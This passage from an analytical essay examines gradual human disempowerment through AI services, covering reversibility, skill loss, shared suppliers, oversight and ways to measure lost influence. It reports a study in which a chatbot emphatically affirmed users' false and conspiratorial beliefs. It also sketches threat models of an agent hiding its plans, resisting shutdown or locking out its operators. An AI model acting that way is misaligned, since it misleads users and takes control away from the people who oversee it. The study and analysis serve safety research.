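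The chatbot usually agreed emphatically with falsehoods the user already believed, such as that relatives and officials were conspiring against them. It seldom invented falsehoods itself. In other conversations, people asked for the exact words to send to a partner and apparently sent them. Some regretted it at once and told the chatbot that the message "wasn't me". Signs that people had acted against their values appeared in 0.018 per cent of conversations, and signs that they had adopted false beliefs appeared in 0.048 per cent. Sharma and colleagues consider these figures a lower bound, because people who regret a message may never return to say so.

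They also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. Users gave lower ratings to conversations in which they had acted against their values. These ratings fit Drexler's description of seductive services, at least for false beliefs, which people can't regret until they discover the mistake.

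Training chatbots to earn high ratings might therefore make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer and helps to train chatbots. They had Claude write 32 answers to each of 360 messages designed to invite disempowering replies, then used the preference model to pick the best answer to each message. The chosen answers were about as disempowering as the answers in general, so such training may not create the problem, but it doesn't remove it.

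The share of rated conversations with such potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell whether the chatbot, its users or the kind of people who leave ratings had changed. They studied only one company's product, and they couldn't follow anyone over time because they looked at each conversation in isolation.

Sharma and colleagues measure harm to individuals, which they distinguish from the more lasting, structural loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe. They suggest the two may be linked, because people who work with AI may outcompete people who don't, even if the work they produce reflects their values less well. More and more of a society's books, laws and advertisements would then express values that nobody fully holds. Whether this is happening can't be determined from the conversations in the study.

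### Creating, learning and organising with the same services

People also use these services to do things they couldn't do before. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, the less creative writers gained most from AI ideas, and their stories might otherwise have found few readers. *Creativity beyond the isolated mind* (2026) argues that whether technology helps or harms creativity depends on the user's expertise, the task and how much the user relies on the output.

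Similar differences appear in learning. A teenager whose school has no physics teacher can ask a chatbot to explain a problem in five different ways. But *Reactive Writers* (2026) cites research in which writing assistants led people to take shortcuts and miss much of what writing normally teaches them. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* describes a study in which students who already enjoyed writing tended to add their own thinking to AI text, while those who struggled were more likely to use it unchanged. The people who could benefit most from AI help may therefore also delegate the most to it.

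People had similar fears about earlier media. In 1954 the United States Senate held hearings on whether comic books turned children into criminals, and publishers responded with a strict code of self-censorship. A historian later found that the psychiatrist who led the campaign had distorted his evidence. Alarm about a new medium is poor evidence of harm, though some fears have proved justified. In 1994, radio stations in Rwanda incited listeners to murder.

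Kulveit and colleagues reply that printing presses and cameras only carried what people had made, whereas AI could gradually take over every human role in producing and spreading culture. The difference is much smaller for today's services, which mostly work at somebody's request and for human readers. People also still use feeds to change their culture deliberately. In 2017 millions of women used the hashtag #MeToo to describe sexual harassment and assault, and powerful men lost their jobs as a result. As in the campaign against foot-binding, taking part became easier once many others had done so. But the Chinese reformers ran their own anti-foot-binding societies, while the women who posted had no say in how the platforms ranked their posts.

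## Whether a services economy makes the loss slower and easier to reverse

A slow loss can be hard to reverse, so speed and reversibility need separate answers. A language can die out over three generations because parents stop speaking it to their children, and it is then very hard to revive. A power cut happens in a second, but the electricity company usually repairs it within hours. Reversibility here means whether people can take back a function they have handed to AI, how much money and effort that would take, how fast they could do it, and who could do it.

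### How fast services could spread

Having to fit services together slows the spread of a services economy. A company could give an agent a whole job and let it work out the steps. To use services instead, someone has to divide the job into tasks, find or build a service for each, and connect them. Technologies that require this kind of reorganisation have often spread slowly. Thomas Edison opened his first New York power station in 1882, but electric motors didn't supply most of the power in American factories until around 1920, partly because owners had to rearrange their factories to benefit.

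Software is much easier to copy than a factory. Once a developer has built a service that reads insurance claims, a second insurer can start using it within days. Services that run on the same language model tend to improve together when its developer updates it. A determined organisation can also move fast, like the software company that doubled its engineers' output of code changes in ten months.

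*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) studied how AI's abilities spread across different kinds of work. In a crashing wave, AI quickly goes from nearly always failing at a group of tasks to nearly always succeeding, and the people who do those tasks get little warning. In a rising tide, AI improves at almost everything at once, but more gradually.

The researchers took more than 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's descriptions of occupations, choosing tasks that involve text and that a language model could help with. They had 41 models attempt examples of these tasks, and people with experience of the work rated the results. A result counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits.

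The results looked like a rising tide. When a task took a person ten times as long, the models' success rate was only about 7 percentage points lower. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from about 60 per cent in mid-2024 to over 70 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. If progress continued at that pace, models would succeed at 88 to 97 per cent of the tasks by 2030, depending on task length. Mertens and colleagues treat this as an upper bound, because computing power and algorithms might improve more slowly in future.

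They argue that a rising tide, in which AI improves at many tasks at once, probably gives governments several years to adapt but leaves displaced workers with fewer places to go, because AI is also getting better at the tasks those workers would move to. A rising tide also weakens one of the things that slows a services economy down, since a developer with a broad model rarely has to build a new service from scratch.

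High success on single tasks doesn't mean that AI can do whole jobs. At the success rates projected for 2030, a job made up of ten such tasks in a row would come out right only 28 to 74 per cent of the time, assuming that failures are independent and nobody checks the work. Organisations that care about mistakes will therefore keep people involved for longer than you would expect from the single-task success rates. Services will probably displace people more slowly than capable agents would, because someone has to divide up the jobs and catch mistakes. The delay is more likely to last years than generations, but nobody has measured it.

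### A slow build-up with a sudden end

Slow change can also end abruptly. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two ways AI could cause a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. In the decisive version, the cause is a single event, such as a superintelligent system escaping human control. In the accumulative version, many smaller harms weaken the economy, political institutions and people's trust in one another, until a shock that society would once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse. Society may partly recover along the way while still becoming more fragile overall.

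An invented example shows how services alone could produce this pattern. Suppose a region's hospitals can do all their scheduling by hand if the software fails. Each year they lose a tenth of that original capacity as some staff leave and others forget how. The emergency departments need 40 per cent of it to stay open during an outage. For six years, outages are a nuisance that ends when the software comes back. In the seventh year, capacity falls below 40 per cent, and an outage of the same length closes the emergency departments.

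Kasirzadeh's scenario, set in 2040, depends on much more than services. It includes AI agents, attacks on power grids through hijacked household devices, and terrorists who use AI to develop pathogens. Automation has also eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. She doesn't try to locate the critical thresholds, so her hypothesis can't be used to judge how close society is to one. But if she is right, a series of harmless outages is weak evidence that the next one will be harmless.

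### Four kinds of reversibility

People may be unable to take back a function for several reasons, which correspond to four kinds of reversibility:

- technical: whether anyone can switch the service off and perform the function another way;
- economic: whether the organisation can afford to do so;
- skill-related: whether enough people still know how to do the work;
- political: whether the people with authority to order the change want it, or others can make them order it.

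The clearest advantage of services is that they are technically easier to remove or replace. An agent with an open-ended goal might have reason to prevent its own shutdown, but a credit scorer does nothing to stop a bank from deleting it. The bank can also replace the scorer without replacing its fraud detector. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* accepts that switching a system off is often an effective safeguard, particularly if the system has clear limits and its operators have tested the shutdown procedure.

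Organisations can also use some services to check others. Suppose two services look for mistakes in benefit decisions, and each misses 10 per cent of them. If their misses are independent, only 1 per cent of mistakes get past both. In general, the share that gets past both is p² + ρp(1 − p), where p is the share that each service misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses. With a correlation of 0.5, which is conceivable if both run on the same language model, 5.5 per cent of mistakes get past both.

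But replacing one service with another doesn't give people their work back. A bank that can choose among five scoring companies is safer than one that depends on a single company, but its loan officers may have no more say in who gets a loan.

### An agency that wants its work back

In a hypothetical example, a public agency has 100 staff who process permits. It replaces 80 of them with ten services, each doing the work of eight people. Later the agency wants to take some of the work back, and it can train eight people a quarter.

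The agency needs three months to take back one service and two and a half years to take back all ten. If it considered each handover separately, it would have concluded every time that it could undo the decision in three months.

The agency will need longer if its trainers have left or if newly trained staff resign:

| People trained each quarter | New staff who leave each quarter | Time to take back all ten services |
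|---|---|---|
| 8 | None | 2.5 years |
| 8 | 5% | 3.5 years |
| 2 | None | 10 years |
| 2 | 5% | Never |

In the last case, the number of trained staff levels off at 40, because by then as many people leave each quarter as the agency trains. If the agency trains *a* people a quarter and a fraction *q* of its trained staff leave each quarter, the number can't rise above *a*/*q*. Losing trainers can therefore make recovery impossible, not just slow, unless the agency finds a new way to train or keep people.

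Links between the services cause further delay. Suppose four of them exchange data too quickly for a person to replace just one. The agency then has to replace all four together, so it must train and pay 32 people for a year before they can take over any of the work.

The agency also needs money to bring the clerks back. If a clerk costs 50,000 a year and a service costs 40,000, rehiring all 80 clerks adds 3.6 million a year to its costs. By then, the ministry has probably spent the savings from the service on something else.

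One agency could avoid much of the training by hiring clerks from other agencies, but not if those agencies have replaced their clerks too. Agencies that plan their handovers separately may all be counting on the same pool of experienced people.

Political reversibility may be the hardest to keep. The 80 former clerks have the strongest reason to demand their jobs back, but they no longer work at the agency and can't strike there. The software supplier still has a contract to defend. A government may also be slow to stop a service it could switch off at any time, as Australia's was with Robodebt.

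### What happens to skills

The best-known evidence that people lose skills when they use AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that began using AI software in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. Doctors then used the software in some examinations and not in others, depending on the date.

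Budzyń and colleagues looked only at colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of the 795 done in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4 per cent of the 648 done in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study has serious limits. It didn't randomly assign patients to the earlier or later period, and the two groups differed in sex and in how often they had sedation. The researchers adjusted for some differences but may have missed others. They didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which can strongly affect how much they find. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a later review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only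 in this study.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The trial covered 5,013 colonoscopies and measured the share in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. Among experienced doctors, the share was 28.3 per cent before AI and 27.2 per cent after its removal. Less experienced doctors found such growths more often while they had AI, and showed no significant gain or loss afterwards.

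Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI with other patients when Budzyń and colleagues measured their performance, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. But the Norwegian trial was too small to settle the question. Its margin of error for experienced doctors allows for a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. Some of the less experienced doctors also performed very few examinations in the last phase.

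Both studies followed doctors who had learned the procedure before they used AI, so neither could detect skills being lost from one generation to the next. Skills could disappear more completely that way, as people who learned without AI retire and are replaced by people who have never worked without it.

A manager's judgment is harder to test than the ability to spot a growth. Dunham (2026), in *AI can solve the problem. But what happens to the manager?*, reports on a paper by the management professor Dirk Lindebaum and colleagues. They argue that managers under time pressure turn to AI instead of talking to the people involved, and so stop gaining the experience that good decisions require. They expect managers to think problems through more carefully if they know they will have to answer for the result. The argument is theoretical, but it suggests organisations can influence how much skill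 people lose.

### Shared suppliers

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update to software that protects other companies' computers. About 8.5 million Windows machines crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines couldn't download the fix, so technicians had to repair them one at a time. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

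*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes between stopping a component and stopping the process it belongs to. CrowdStrike quickly stopped its faulty update, but the disruption continued because so many organisations depended on machines the update had already crashed.

The fault was in an ordinary update rather than an AI service, but AI services can create the same kind of dependence, because services with different names and sellers may run on one company's model. A backup can also share a weakness with the service it is meant to replace. A hospital might keep a second scheduling service for emergencies without realising that both need the same data centre.

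The damage from the 2024 outage was limited partly because people could still do much of the work without the computers. In India, for example, some airline staff wrote boarding passes by hand. The same outage would have done more harm in a society that had handed over more of its work to computers and kept fewer people who could do it without them.

A supplier can also put pressure on its customers while everything is working. If an agency would need two and a half years to leave, the supplier can raise its price at the next renewal, which leaves the agency in much the same position as the transport director with a bad fallback.

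### Handovers that people have reversed

California showed in November 2026 how quickly a government can restrict an AI system. On 5 November, three driverless Waymo cars entered a closed section of freeway near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November. Waymo then stopped its freeway rides in other states too, although the order covered only California.

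The cars still carry passengers on city streets, so the regulator took back one function without shutting down the system. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the restriction will remain until Waymo corrects the problems. Waymo had paused freeway rides in May and later resumed them, but the DMV found that the company's earlier corrections hadn't worked.

A self-driving car is an agent by Drexler's test, so a quick reversal doesn't always require keeping to services. This reversal was easy in all four respects, because the DMV could change a permit, Waymo could continue its city business, most people still knew how to drive, and few depended on driverless freeway rides. The same order would be much harder to give in a city where most people had no car and had never learned to drive.

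Some companies have also brought back staff after replacing them with AI. Bussewitz (2026), in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants you back*, reports that the Swedish payments company Klarna began recruiting human customer service staff again in 2025. Its chief executive acknowledged that it had relied too much on a chatbot. Ford said in June 2026 that it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers after AI quality-control tools performed worse than expected.

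It is hard to know how often companies reverse a decision to replace workers with AI, partly because they don't always announce it. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) reports that in some studies roughly a third of companies that tried to replace workers with AI had either rehired some of them or regretted the decision. That figure is weak evidence about reversibility, because it may include companies that regretted the decision but didn't undo it.

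Employers may also have to offer better terms to bring back workers they replaced with AI. SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026) describes a survey of British and American workers by SHL, a company that sells recruitment tests. Among workers whose employers had replaced them with AI and then asked them back, 51 per cent wanted a substantial pay rise and 42 per cent wanted assurances about job security. Workers regain bargaining power when an employer finds it still needs them, at least if they still have the skills and haven't settled into another job.

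All these reversals happened because the AI performed badly. Klarna and Ford had business reasons to bring people back, and Waymo's mistakes were visible on a public road. The owner of a service that works well has no such reason, even if thousands of services like it are weakening people's influence. A company is unlikely to rehire its clerks just because a town's residents have lost bargaining power. These cases are good evidence that people can still correct failures, but much weaker evidence that they could reverse a gradual loss of influence caused by services that work well.

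### Dependence and permanent loss

Depending heavily on AI is different from losing control permanently, which would mean having no realistic way to ever regain it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that failing to recover by a certain date doesn't prove that the loss is permanent. Anyone who claims that a loss is permanent has to explain why every realistic way to regain control will remain unavailable.

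By this standard, even the agency that can never retrain more than 40 people under current conditions hasn't suffered a permanent loss, because a legislature could pay for a training college. The loss would become permanent if nobody who wanted the college could ever again get it built.

People have recovered skills they had given up. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars in the late 1990s, then brought the subject back in 2015 because of worries about attacks on satellite navigation. Other institutions had never stopped teaching it, so the knowledge was still available. From the late nineteenth century, people even revived Hebrew as an everyday spoken language, after many centuries of using it mainly for prayer, study and writing.

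Lost knowledge alone is therefore a weak reason to think the loss of control would be permanent, at least if books and recordings survive. A stronger argument is that people who lose influence also lose the means of regaining it. But this makes the loss permanent only if no later crisis, election or change of mind among the powerful could restore that influence, and nobody has shown that.

A loss of control that lasts 40 years doesn't meet the strict definition, because it isn't permanent, but it still spans most people's working lives. The time needed to take a function back may be a more useful practical measure than permanence, because an organisation can estimate that time and check whether it is growing.

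### Keeping a way back

An organisation can keep some people doing the work by hand. The permit agency could retain eight more clerks to process a random tenth of its applications. This would cost 400,000 a year, or about a ninth of what it saved by replacing all 80. If each of these clerks could train one newcomer a quarter, the agency could still return all the work to clerks in two and a half years. It could also use their decisions to find where the services go wrong.

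The Polish results give some reason to doubt that staff can keep their skills by working both with and without AI. The doctors continued to perform some examinations without it, but they seem to have found fewer growths in those examinations. Fallback staff may therefore need to work entirely without the service, at least for long periods. They would also have to write down what they do. Experts told Bussewitz that companies often haven't documented their procedures well, so some of the knowledge is lost when staff leave.

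Drills can show whether a fallback works. In 2013 the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, after flight data showed that handling errors had increased. An office could similarly switch off a service for a day, and might discover that nobody has the right password or that a second service stops working too. A one-day drill is a poor test of a long outage, though, because staff can postpone difficult cases until the next morning.

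Using several suppliers protects mainly against outages and price rises. If a service is down 1 per cent of the time, its customers are without it for about 88 hours a year. With two independent suppliers, both would be down at once for less than an hour a year. But if half of each supplier's downtime comes from a data centre they share, customers would still be without both for about 44 hours. Having several suppliers also does nothing to preserve human skills, because a company's staff can still lose the ability to do the work themselves.

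All three measures cost money every year and may seem useless until something fails. Part of the benefit also goes to other firms. For instance, one firm's fallback staff could train others in a crisis. Firms will therefore probably do too little voluntarily, as in the example of the 100 firms.

Governments can require such preparations. Since January 2025, European Union law has required banks and insurers to have plans for leaving the suppliers of their most important digital services. The aim is to keep financial services running, and a bank can comply by planning to switch to another AI supplier, without keeping any loan officers who could do the work.

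## Whether the loss would be harder to notice and to resist

Fallback staff and exit plans are useful only if somebody decides to use them. People must first notice that they are losing influence, work out who is responsible, and act together. Each of these steps could be easier or harder in an economy of services than with a single powerful AI agent.

### A loss that feels like an improvement

An agent that wanted control would have reason to hide its plans, and a capable one might hide them well. But at some point it would have to act, for instance by locking its operators out, and people would recognise that as an attack. Services have no such plans, but the loss of control they cause could go unnoticed because it doesn't look like one.

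Suppose a town council uses an AI service to sort planning applications. Decisions take days instead of months, the councillors still vote on each application, and builders put up more houses. A resident who senses that the town has less say over its own growth would struggle to name one change for the worse. People usually look for causes when something goes wrong, so these results would give them little reason to look.

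In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux says losing agency to AI might feel like a convenience or even a relief. He thinks the subtlest danger is that AI will shape the options people choose from, because people never learn about the options it leaves out.

Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, argues that a loss of control over culture is especially hard to see. People notice when they can't find work, but culture shapes what they want, so a change in their wants doesn't feel like a loss. If so, boycotts and elections are poor safeguards, because they only work when people object. The argument is difficult to test, since people could be content whether or not they had lost control. The Chinese campaign against foot-binding also shows that people can turn against a custom their culture taught them to value. Economic losses are less obvious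 than Sahoo suggests, because a worker can lose bargaining power while keeping her job.

A loss of control that is merely slow is easier to notice than one might expect, as long as somebody keeps measuring people's influence. For example, a yearly score for that influence might vary at random by about 3 points. A statistician could fit a straight line to the scores and call the decline clear once the slope is at least twice its standard error, the usual measure of how far chance could have shifted it.

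| Fall per year | Years until the decline is clear | Points lost by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 |

The slowest decline takes three times as long to detect as the fastest, but people have lost less by the time they detect it. People can detect these declines only if someone took the early readings, because a person who compares each year with the one before would probably miss all three.

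*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not notice subtle losses of control until they have already given up their authority. It suggests that studies following the same systems over time might catch the decline earlier. People would notice a sudden takeover by an agent without such studies, but by then they might be able to do little about it.

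### Who takes the blame

If a single agent seized control, people would probably know which system had done it and which company had built it. Responsibility for the effects of services is harder to assign. Suppose a bank wrongly refuses a loan. A credit agency supplied the score, another company provided the language model that read the payslips, a consultant chose the cut-off, and a loan officer signed the letter. All four can show that they did their part as agreed.

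In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how the nearest person often takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over the system. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person who absorbs the blame similarly protects the system and its makers.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots lost control of the plane. Public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes. Elish emphasizes the automation, which had left pilots with less practice at the manual flying they suddenly had to do.

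The Detroit investigators who took the blame for a false facial recognition match were in a similar position, and so is a loan officer who has four minutes to review each file. Blaming her is unfair. It also leaves the cause in place, because the bank can dismiss her, keep the service and tell the public it has dealt with the problem.

Elish's idea applies to failures, though. People can also lose influence while every service works exactly as its supplier promised. There is no accident to investigate, and nobody is blamed, even unfairly.

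Courts struggle with harms that have many small causes. They usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant, and in the example of the 100 firms, each firm could truthfully answer that 99 per cent of it would have happened anyway. California's highest court dealt with a related problem in 1980, in a case about DES, a pregnancy drug that caused cancer in some of the daughters of women who took it. Many daughters couldn't prove which company had made their mothers' pills, so the court allowed them to claim from the manufacturers in proportion to each one's share of the market. But those daughters had a diagnosed illness and the companies had all sold the same drug, whereas a town that has lost its say over credit or planning has no diagnosis or common product to use as evidence.

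### Why separate services may be easier to check

An auditor can send a credit scorer a thousand applications, send them again with only the addresses changed, and see whether the scores differ. The scorer has no aims that would give it a reason to behave differently during a test, whereas an agent with its own aims might behave well whenever it suspected one. Customers can also write conditions into a contract, such as a right to inspect the service, to take their records elsewhere, or to pay less if mistakes increase. A warehouse union can negotiate about the program that sets its members' shifts, even though it may not know how to negotiate about AI in general.

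These advantages over a single agent make a faulty service fairly easy to trace to its supplier, but they help much less with the combined effect of services that each pass inspection. Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 10 per cent of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all five refuse one good applicant in 100,000, but if they use the same score and cut-off, they all refuse the same one in ten. An auditor who examines one lender at a time finds a 10 per cent error rate in both cases. A regulator could discover the difference by comparing the lenders' decisions about the same people, but only if it had the power to collect those decisions.

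Bargaining over one service at a time has a similar weakness. The warehouse union might win longer notice of shift changes, then find two years later that another service has made most of the shifts unnecessary.

### Measuring what people still control

Kulveit and colleagues propose several measures, including the share of major company decisions that AI makes and AI's share of the economy, counted separately from labour and capital. Both could miss a large change. AI made none of the major decisions in the supermarket chain whose purchasing service drove out local farms. AI's share of the economy could even fall as people relied on it more, because in Korinek and Suh's model a service that gets cheaper can take a smaller share of spending while doing the same work.

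More generally, how much people use AI doesn't always show how much control they have lost. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that people who have AI write all their code aren't necessarily disempowered, and that many would say it is doing valuable work for them. The post suggests combining usage figures with other evidence, such as interviews with the people who use the AI. *Tracking AI Influence*, a website that collects indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and society, needs the same caution, because AI's influence can grow without reducing people's influence.

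*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) uses social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions, to measure who has the power to decide. It studies decisive coalitions, which are groups that get their way whenever their members agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if it needs all its members to get its way.

For example, a bank has a lending committee of five people who decide by majority. Any three of them form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. The bank then replaces some members with services whose scores count as votes.

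| Members of the committee | Coalitions of people only | Mixed coalitions | Coalitions of services only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 people, 2 services | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 people, 3 services | 0 | 9 | 1 |

With two services on the committee, the three people can still settle a case by themselves if they all agree. After one more person is replaced, the remaining two can never do so, but the three services can. Counting the human members would show only a drop from three to two, not why this replacement matters more than the others.

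The worst outcome in Moon and Boudreaux's model is that one minimal coalition decides everything. If that coalition were three executives, most people would have lost control, though humans would still have it. Moon and Boudreaux therefore propose tracking the coalitions' membership as well as their number and size.

If a service chooses which applications the five committee members see, counting votes would miss its influence, because all ten coalitions would still consist of people. Moon and Boudreaux list this kind of agenda control as one of three ways people lose agency, so auditors would also need to examine who draws up the list of options. Moon and Boudreaux recommend minimum levels of human participation in areas such as democratic government and critical infrastructure. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how a new AI model might affect human decision-making.

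### Signs that are easy to misread

Boudreaux suggests some simpler signs, such as how often people override AI recommendations, how long they have to decide, and how many tasks one system handles. Override rates are easy to collect but hard to interpret. Suppose a service is wrong 10 per cent of the time and loan officers catch half its mistakes, so they override 5 per cent of its recommendations. If the override rate later falls to 1 per cent, the service may now be wrong only 2 per cent of the time, with the officers still catching half its mistakes. Or it may still be wrong 10 per cent of the time, with the officers now catching only a tenth of its mistakes.

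The bank could find out by planting 100 recommendations that it knows to be wrong. The officers would stop about 50 in the first case and about 10 in the second. But according to a comment on *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, deliberate tests of oversight tend to look for the failures people expect. They can miss an organisation whose staff correctly identify a problem but respond slowly, or don't respond because they fear legal liability.

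Another approach is the index defined in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), which subtracts the result a person can expect with an AI adviser from the result she could have got alone. Both results are judged by her original goals. If an investor could have earned 100 alone but can expect only 90 with the adviser, the index is 10. If she can expect 130, it is −30, so good advice doesn't count as a loss. The index doesn't cover advice that changes her goals, which the paper leaves for future work. What people could achieve alone would also become harder to estimate if hardly anyone still invested without AI.

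For culture, Sahoo proposes a Cultural Human Influence Index, a weighted average of four scores. They measure how much popular culture people create, how much of the selection and distribution people do, how much people interact with each other instead of with AI, and how diverse AI's output is compared with people's. Regulators would start a review if any score fell by more than a set number of points within 12 months. If the limit were 5 points, a score could fall by 4 points a year, from 80 to zero in twenty years, without triggering a review. Sahoo also proposes fixed warning levels, which would catch such a decline if they were set high enough.

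A single figure can also hide who has lost influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses a scale from 0 (no meaningful human agency) to 1 (strong human influence), and acknowledges that the scale doesn't show how influence is distributed among people. A score of 0.5 could mean that everyone had lost half their influence or that half the population had lost all of it. *The AI Power Disparity Index* would measure how power is shifting among the groups with a stake in AI. This would help track whether a few companies were taking control, but it would be less useful if all the groups were losing influence together, since their relative power might not change.

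### The missing baseline

Moon and Boudreaux state that there are no widely accepted measures of the erosion of human decision-making. Some related trends, such as labour's share of income, have long records. Sharma and colleagues found a rise in potentially disempowering conversations, but it covers only about a year.

Opinion surveys go back further. Since 1952 the American National Election Studies, an academic survey, has asked people whether they agree that people like them have no say in what the government does. The question is useful because it is directly about influence, but the answers record how people feel, and people who had lost influence without noticing would give a misleading answer. Agreement also rose considerably long before generative AI existed.

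Researchers have occasionally reconstructed a baseline after a gradual change. In the 1960s most experts considered the amount of lead in Americans' bodies normal, because everyone they compared had breathed fumes from leaded petrol. The geochemist Clair Patterson estimated natural levels from the chemistry of rocks and seawater, and concluded in 1965 that typical Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount of lead. Researchers later used old Greenland ice to trace the growth of lead pollution. The United States began phasing lead out of petrol in the 1970s.

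That is an encouraging precedent, because people adopted leaded petrol for convenience, through millions of separate purchases, and no adversary was involved. But influence leaves no physical record like the lead in the ice. Researchers could study old minutes, staff lists and case files to see who used to decide what in a particular bank or ministry, but these records won't show every informal way a clerk or customer got a decision changed.

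### Acting together without an enemy

A visible attack can unite people quickly. Americans were deeply divided about entering the Second World War until Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, and the next day Congress declared war with only one vote against. A hostile AI agent might unite people in the same way, although it could also sabotage their response. AI services wouldn't sabotage a campaign to regain control, but the campaign would have to oppose arrangements that many people chose for themselves, rather than an enemy. Any firm that gave up a useful service alone would also be at a disadvantage to its competitors.

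Some researchers think this makes gradual disempowerment particularly hard to prevent. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, published in October 2026, says in its headline that it may be the hardest scenario to stop, and one researcher calls it a civilisation-scale problem. Landymore (2026), in *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI*, quotes Jay Chooi from the CBS report. Chooi, who heads a company that evaluates the role of robots in workplaces, puts gradual disempowerment at the top of his list and says many people feel powerless because solving it would take an effort by all of society.

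David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, told Robert Wiblin in August 2025 that he put the chance of losing much of what humanity values by 2100 at 70 to 80 per cent. People who chose to work on the problem may be gloomier about it than most researchers. Davidson, for example, thinks it unlikely that everyone will lose control if engineers can make AI do what its users intend.

### What Hollywood writers won and kept

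The agreement that ended the Hollywood writers' strike in September 2023 is one of the clearest cases of people limiting AI in their own work. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* reports that studios promised to tell writers when material they were given came from AI, and not to force writers to use AI tools. The union also secured a way to challenge the use of writers' existing work to train AI, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2023).

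Besides protecting pay, these terms require disclosure, which helps a writer detect AI's role in a script, and let her refuse AI tools, which gives her some effective control over how she works. Writers struck for nearly five months to win them.

The writers' union, the WGA, has a new contract that runs from May 2026 to May 2030 and keeps the 2023 terms except where negotiators changed them. The A.V. Club found little new in it on AI beyond a rule that makes it slightly harder for studios to license scripts for AI training. In TheWrap's *Writers Guild Releases Tentative Agreement With AMPTP*, the union's leaders say their most significant achievement was rescuing the health plan, which was under pressure from rising medical costs and a shrinking industry.

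The writers who get work have therefore kept their say over AI, but none of these rules requires a studio to order a script. If studios need fewer writers, the same protections will cover fewer people, and a future strike will have less force. Meanwhile, the union can watch for changes that a single writer would miss. Tom Fontana, one of its presidents, listed monitoring AI trends as part of its work between negotiations (WGA). *Summer 2026* (2026), the magazine of the screen actors' union SAG-AFTRA, reports that actors also won further AI protections in 2026 and that 91.42 per cent of those who voted approved their contract.

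### School bans and the 2026 elections

New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest school districts in the United States, announced bans on students' use of generative AI in September 2026. The bans solve a problem that parents would struggle to solve separately. A parent who keeps her son away from chatbots may worry that his classmates will get better marks with less effort, but a district can set one rule for everybody. Schools can't easily control what students do at home, though, and a ban on students' use doesn't by itself limit the services that administrators use to make decisions about students.

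The bans come closer to addressing a loss of influence than a complaint about prices would, because a child who never learns to write an argument will find it harder to take part in one later. Parents and teachers can also see the problem in a piece of homework, while it is much harder to see in a ministry's decisions.

AI was also an issue in the November 2026 US elections, in arguments over job losses and the effect of data centres on electricity bills. People can see both harms. Households can see a rise in electricity costs on their monthly bills, but nothing comparable would show them how much influence they had lost. Even when Robodebt sent Australians false debt notices, and one government department was clearly responsible, it took years to stop the scheme. A gradual loss of influence would be harder still to campaign against, because it would come without notices and have hundreds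 of small causes.

Opposition to visible harms can protect people's influence as a side effect. Rules that slow layoffs keep employers dependent on their workers for longer, and a town that blocks a data centre uses its power to decide what gets built there. But a government could also subsidise electricity and pay displaced workers an income without giving anyone more say over the services that rank their news or score their loan applications. Voters who wanted only cheaper electricity would then have little reason to keep campaigning.
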